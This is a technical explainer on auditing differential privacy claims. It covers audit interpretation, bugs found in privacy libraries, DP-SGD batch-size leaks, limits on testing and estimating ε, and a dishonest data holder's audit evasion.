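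Blank or mislabelled images make good canaries because they are unusual, but this also makes them easy for a filter to catch. The audits may therefore have measured how well the filter removes canaries, and a subtler record might get through and leak as much as it would without the filter. Modi and colleagues designed canaries to evade the filter and still measured less leakage with the filter than without it. They consider planted gradients a possible weakness, but a developer can rule these out by computing the gradients herself and keeping the intermediate models secret.

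The filter may also drop unusual records that belong to real people. Those people gain privacy, but the model learns less about anyone like them. Modi and colleagues found that this effect was mild when minority groups were large enough or the filter dropped few records.

They leave open whether the filtered algorithm is more private than its proof implies or the existing tests are too weak. Further attacks could show that the tests are too weak, but failed attacks cannot show that the algorithm is more private, which would take a proof or the best possible attack. The best attack on Alice's randomised answer is easy to work out, so the 57% is a true limit for someone who has narrowed her answer down to two possibilities. Nobody knows the best attack on a finished neural network. Modi and colleagues hope that an algorithm which keeps resisting attack will prompt theorists to look for a proof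 of a smaller ε.

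## What a failed or a passed audit establishes

A program fails an audit if the lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value, and otherwise passes. If an attack on even one pair of neighbouring datasets succeeds more often than ε = 1 allows, the mechanism does not satisfy ε = 1. Passing does not prove the claimed ε, however many attacks were tried, because another pair, a better attack or more runs might still reveal a violation.

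### What a failed audit refutes

A failed audit is strong but not conclusive evidence that a program violates its privacy guarantee. If an auditor tests 20 correct programs at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 64%. Repeating a failed audit with fresh runs removes most of the doubt, since a correct program would fail twice in a row at most 0.25% of the time.

The claim also includes δ and a definition of neighbouring datasets, so the auditor has to test with the same ones. The attacks by Pradhan and colleagues exceeded the ε for adding or removing a record because they replaced a record instead, not because the software was faulty. If the definitions match and an attack still exceeds ε, the fault is in the proof or the program.

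*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports an error in a proof from a 2020 paper that Kulkarni co-wrote. The proof concerns programs that collect items such as words from many users and release as many as they safely can. Each user adds weight to some items, and the program adds Gaussian noise to the totals and releases the items whose noisy totals are above a threshold. The noise is sufficient only if one user can move the whole list of totals by a distance of at most 1, which the 2020 paper claimed to prove for one way of assigning weights.

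Algorithmist, Kulkarni's system of AI research agents, found two neighbouring databases with three items whose totals are 1.032 apart. The published proof had confused a matrix's eigenvalues, none of which exceeds 1, with its largest singular value, which can exceed 1. The counterexample is arithmetic, so it needs no confidence level. In an audit using the one-run method, Algorithmist also found that an implementation did not meet its claimed guarantee.

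### Faults in privacy libraries

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, February 2026) reports a study of 12 open-source privacy libraries. The paper's tool runs a program on one dataset and records the input and output of each step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, but replaces the output of each noisy step with the recorded one. The rest of the program should behave identically, and if it doesn't, it is using private data without adding noise. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step differ by more than the sensitivity the programmer declared.

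These checks need two runs instead of thousands and show where the fault is. A second version tests noisy steps that the auditor does not trust by running each one many times on its own. The table lists some of the faults.

| Software | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK, logistic regression | Clips extreme values, then calculates with the unclipped data | One outlier can change the result by any amount |
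| Synthcity, PrivBayes | The formula for the noise can give zero | The program releases exact values |
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Uses only the lower limit of a feature's range to set the noise | Too little noise, or none if the limit is zero |
| MOSTLY AI, numeric columns | Runs two noisy steps but counts the cost of one | The true cost can be twice the reported ε |
| dpmm, two algorithms | Reads the range of possible values from the private data | One person's extreme value can show in the output |
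| Opacus, DP-SGD | Uses the exact size of the dataset as a setting | The size can leak, which matters if neighbours differ by one added record |

Cebere and colleagues count 13 privacy violations. One of the errors they describe, in SmartNoise SQL, only made the software report a larger ε than necessary. Developers seem to have introduced another, in the Private-PGM library, when they moved an algorithm to new software; the original research code had the right sensitivity.

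A program could use private data in a way that never affects its output. A warning from the tool therefore shows that the program breaks a rule its proof relies on, but doesn't measure how far, if at all, the true ε exceeds the claimed one.

The tool found no violations in JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP or the algorithms it tested from Google and OpenDP. Cebere and colleagues stress that this does not prove those programs correct. The tool checks only the datasets and program paths that the tester tries, and could miss a failure that happens in 0.01% of runs.

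### A divisor that depends on the data

The Opacus fault is part of a wider problem with DP-SGD. The standard proof covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, but training software usually divides this sum by a batch size before updating the model. Dividing by a fixed number cannot increase ε, but a divisor calculated from the number of records changes when someone adds a record.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) works out the consequences. Suppose the program divides by the expected batch size, which is the number of records times the sampling rate. Going from 1,000 records to 1,001 shrinks the noise in the update by 0.1%, too little to detect in a single number. But the update contains one noisy number for each model parameter, and an adversary who sees a million of them can estimate the standard deviation of the noise to within about 0.07%. From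 one training step, the adversary can therefore tell the two datasets apart about as well as a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1.4 would allow, even if the gradients reveal nothing.

The most recent versions of Opacus that Wang and colleagues examined round the expected batch size down to a whole number, so adding a record usually doesn't change it. But at a sampling rate of 1%, going from 999 records to 1,000 raises the divisor from 9 to 10. This changes the noise by 10%, which the same adversary would detect every time.

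Wang and colleagues distinguish potential violations from real ones. The new guarantees they proved for the divided versions become weaker than the standard one as the number of parameters grows, but this shows only that the leakage might be larger, because the new proof may be loose. When every step uses all the data, their calculation for each pair of datasets is exact, so the violations are real. They also audited single training steps of four published methods, three of which use Opacus, and all four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows.

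These audits used small datasets because larger ones would have taken too much computing. The results refute the standard ε for those programs in those settings, but do not show that large models leak much more than their developers claim. With a million records and a million parameters, and without rounding, the divisor adds a μ of only about 0.0014 per step, or 0.14 over 10,000 steps. A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor in advance, or by defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ by the replacement of one record, which keeps the number of records the same.

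Earlier audits of DP-SGD, including those by Nasr, Steinke, Xiang and their colleagues, tested the undivided sum, so they could not have found this leak with any number of runs.

### Verifying a claim is as hard as breaking it

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, asked how many runs it would take to verify a privacy claim from an algorithm's outputs. Their tester must accept an algorithm that meets the claim, and reject one that misses it by more than a chosen margin, each with probability at least two thirds. An ordinary audit guarantees only that it will rarely fail an algorithm that meets the claim.

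They proved that any such tester can also be used as an attack:

1. Suppose the tester needs r outputs from each of two neighbouring datasets. Take an algorithm that misses the claim by more than the margin, and let D and D′ be its worst-case pair.
2. An adversary receives r outputs, which all come from D or all come from D′.
3. He knows the algorithm, so he generates r more outputs from D himself. He gives both batches to the tester as if they came from two neighbouring datasets.
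4. If the outputs he received came from D, both batches have the same distribution, as they would under perfect privacy, and the tester probably accepts. If they came from D′, it probably rejects.
5. The verdict tells him which dataset produced the outputs, and he is right at least two thirds of the time.

A privacy claim that someone can verify with few runs is therefore weak. Suppose the tester must accept ε = 0.1 and reject ε = 0.2. An adversary needs about 19 answers from a randomised response with ε = 0.2 to tell yes from no with the same reliability, so the tester needs at least as many runs. If the tester must accept ε = 0.01 and reject ε = 0.02, it needs at least about 1,900.

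For pure differential privacy, no finite number of runs is enough to verify a claimed ε if the tester knows nothing about the algorithm. Suppose a program claims ε = 1 and displays a certain message once in a million runs with Alice's record and once in 2.7 million without it, which is within the claim. A faulty version displays the message once in a million runs with her record and once in a trillion without it, so its ε is about 13.8. In 1,000 runs with her record and 1,000 without it, a tester would almost certainly never see the message from either version. A billion runs would expose this fault, but not a similar one with a much rarer message.

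The (ε, δ) version allows sufficiently rare failures, which makes testing possible, but testing takes many runs. The table gives the number of runs for each dataset, leaving out constant factors. Here n is the number of possible outputs and β is the probability of the least likely one. The margin α applies to ε in the first row and to δ in the second.

| Guarantee | Tester knows only the possible outputs | Tester also has a description of all the output probabilities, which may be false |
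|---|---|---|
| Pure | No finite number | At least 1/(βα²); (ln n)/(α²β²) is enough |
| (ε, δ) | At least nearly n, and at least 1/α²; n/α² is enough | √n/α² is enough |

In the coin-flip survey, the less likely answer has a probability of 1/4. Given a description, checking ε to within 0.1 would take roughly 1,000 runs. If the rarest output had a probability of one in a million, the same check would take at least about 100 million runs. Without a description, checking δ to within 10⁻⁸, a typical value for δ itself, would take at least about 10¹⁶ runs.

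All these figures are for one pair of datasets. A tester can try random pairs if she accepts that a small share of them may violate the claim. For an algorithm with two outputs at ε = 1, allowing 1% for bad outputs and 1% for bad pairs, Gilbert and McMillan's formula gives about 300 million runs. Such a test could still accept a program that treats one nine-digit number differently. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either the verifier must accept a weak guarantee or the owner must reveal more about the algorithm.

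### What smoothness assumptions restore

Estimating ε runs into the same difficulty. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) proves that, whatever accuracy and reliability are required, no program that estimates ε from outputs alone and is certain to stop eventually can achieve them for every mechanism. This is true even if the program already has the right pair of datasets and decides during the run how many outputs to collect. It has to stop at some point, and a mechanism can have a revealing output that is unlikely to appear before then.

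The lower bounds from audits remain valid despite the theorem, but without further assumptions nobody can guarantee that they are close to the true value of ε. Zero, for example, is a valid lower bound for every mechanism, but it gives no information about how large ε is.

Gorla and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the output probabilities change smoothly. For example, if all outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the slope of their probability density is never steeper than 1, the density stays between 1/2 and 3/2, because it must average 1. Outputs are therefore not rare in any part of the range. An estimator can then divide the range into narrow bins, count how many outputs from each dataset fall into each bin, and take the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two datasets' counts in a bin. Gorla and colleagues show how many bins and outputs are enough for any desired accuracy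 on this range, as long as the slope stays below 2.

To cover every possible record, they also assume that the probabilities change smoothly with the input, so the estimator needs to compare only a grid of inputs. For Laplace noise restricted to this range at ε = 1, an accuracy of 0.1 requires about 450 inputs and 100,000 pairs.

The smoothness assumption is itself a strong privacy claim. If both densities stay between 1/2 and 3/2, their ratio cannot exceed 3, so the assumption alone guarantees that ε is at most 1.1. The assumption also rules out some ordinary mechanisms. The restricted Laplace noise satisfies it at ε = 1 but not at ε = 1.25.

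A company could lie about smoothness as well as about ε. If the estimate contradicts the company's claims, at least one is false. If the estimate agrees, the company may be honest, or may have hidden a leak in a narrow spike that the estimator missed. Gorla and colleagues offer a partial check of smoothness, based on how much the counts in adjacent bins may differ. Passing it does not prove smoothness, and in their experiments the check worked poorly when the true slope was close to the claimed one.

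### A dishonest data holder

*Curator Attack* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) shows how a data holder can use rare outputs to pass an audit with a false privacy claim. Very small probabilities are hard to estimate, so some auditing tools ignore them. Of the tools studied, DP-Sniper compares only groups of outputs above a minimum probability, and MPL ignores outputs whose probability density is too low. A dishonest data holder can put the leak in outputs that fall below these limits.

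Suppose a tool considers only attacks that raise false alarms at least 1% of the time. A data holder claims ε = 0.1 and adds the right noise, but publishes Alice's full record in one release out of 10,000. At a 1% false alarm rate, the claim allows a detection rate of up to 1.105%, and the best attack reaches 1.115%. Telling these rates apart would take millions of runs. Without the 1% limit, an auditor could refute pure differential privacy with a single release that contained Alice's record, because such a release is impossible if her record isn't in the data.

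Wang and colleagues tested the tools DP-Sniper, MPL and Delta-Siege, along with the 2023 audit of DP-SGD by Nasr and colleagues. They found that each of the four missed some false privacy claims, and that some of the tools also rejected valid ones.

A data holder who controls the software could cheat more simply by giving the auditor a different program from the one that processes people's data. No analysis of the outputs the auditor receives would reveal the substitution.

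### A program without noise

An honestly run audit can also be too small to show that a program gives no protection at all. Kulkarni describes a program, also designed by Algorithmist, that extracts common phrases from users' texts. The agents checked it with the one-run audit, using 200 canary users, each included with probability one half. The attack's guesses were right about 53% of the time, so the program passed at ε = 1, 4 and 8.

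The agents then removed all the noise and repeated the audit. Without randomness, a program whose output ever depends on one person's record satisfies no finite ε. The attack guessed correctly all 100 times. Yet the audit could not reject the claim of ε = 4, because its *p*-value was 0.168 and rejection required a value below 0.05. The *p*-value is an upper limit on the probability that a program satisfying the claim would give a result at least this extreme.

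The theorem by Steinke and colleagues, which compares correct guesses with coin flips, explains the figure. At ε = 4, each coin lands heads with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 0.982, so the chance that 100 coins all land heads is 0.982^100, or about 0.163. The audit used δ = e^(−10), or about 0.000045, so the theorem adds a correction of at most

2 × 200 × 0.000045 × 0.298 ≈ 0.005,

where 0.298 is the chance of exactly 99 heads. The sum is 0.168.

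At ε = 4, differential privacy allows an attacker to be right up to 98.2% of the time, so 100 correct guesses in a row are not enough to reject the claim. The attack would have needed at least 166 correct guesses without a mistake, and a few more to allow for δ. The same 100 guesses do refute any claim that ε is below about 3.5, which is the highest lower bound that 100 guesses can establish.

The noise-free test shows that the earlier pass at ε = 4 was little evidence that the program was private, because the audit would have passed it with or without its noise. Kulkarni acknowledges this and suggests using at least 2,000 canaries or examining the totals before the program applies its threshold. Other auditors could likewise first check whether their audit catches a deliberately broken version of the program.

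How much a pass should reassure a developer depends on how often the audit would catch a violation. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that her program violates its privacy claim, and the audit never fails a correct program. If the audit would catch half of violations, a pass lowers her estimate to 11%. If it would catch 95% of them, a pass lowers her estimate to about 1%. If it would catch none, her estimate stays at 20%.

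### Audits, proofs and code checks

Other ways of checking a privacy claim rely on different assumptions. In *formal verification*, a computer checks a proof that a program satisfies the definition. According to Cebere and colleagues, few developers use it, because it usually means rewriting the program in a specialised language. Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics offer a compromise, in which developers build programs from approved parts and the library tracks sensitivity. *Zero-knowledge proofs* are a cryptographic way for a data holder to show, without revealing the data, that it ran a particular algorithm.

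| Method | What it assumes | What success establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical audit | The auditor runs the real program and uses valid statistics | A lower bound on ε | Untested records, rare outputs, better attacks |
| Written proof | The reasoning is right and the program follows the algorithm | An upper bound on ε for every dataset and adversary | Mistakes in the proof or the program |
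| Recording and replaying a run | The tester can read the code, control its random numbers and mark the noisy steps | No error on the tested datasets | Other datasets and paths through the program |
| Formal verification | The checker is sound and its model of the program is accurate | A guarantee for the program as modelled | Anything outside the model, such as rounding errors |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography is secure | The data holder ran the algorithm it described | Flaws in that algorithm |

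An audit can expose errors in the proof, the code or the arithmetic because it does not depend on anyone's understanding of why a program is private. A proof, however, covers records and adversaries that no audit will test.

### Claims that the evidence supports

NIST wrote its 2025 guidelines for organisations that have to judge a vendor's promise of differential privacy. Such an organisation may see only a summary of an audit. The table shows which claims that summary may and may not include.

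| Evidence | Justified claim | Unjustified claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of 2.2 at 95% confidence; the developer claims 2 | The claim is false at that confidence level, for the stated δ and definition of neighbouring | The true ε is 2.2 |
| Lower bound of 2.2; the developer claims 4 | This attack did not refute the claim | The program satisfies ε = 4 |
| Lower bound of 0 | This attack found no leak with this many runs | The program leaks nothing |
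| Lower bound of 0.5; a proof gives 8 | The true ε is probably between 0.5 and 8 | The developer can safely add less noise |
| No violation with 1,000 random canaries | The audit found no violation for these records | No record leaks more than the claim allows |
| An attack on the finished model fails | This attack fails if the adversary sees only that model | The model is safe if the adversary also sees the training steps |
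| Lower bound of 9.1 that assumes a Gaussian trade-off curve | ε is at least 9.1 if the curve is Gaussian | ε is at least 9.1 for any mechanism with these error rates |
| The audit also passes a version without noise | The audit is too weak to test this claim | The pass supports the claim |
| A valid proof and a passed audit that catches deliberately broken versions | The proof limits ε, and the audit found no sign that the program departs from it | The audit has verified the program |
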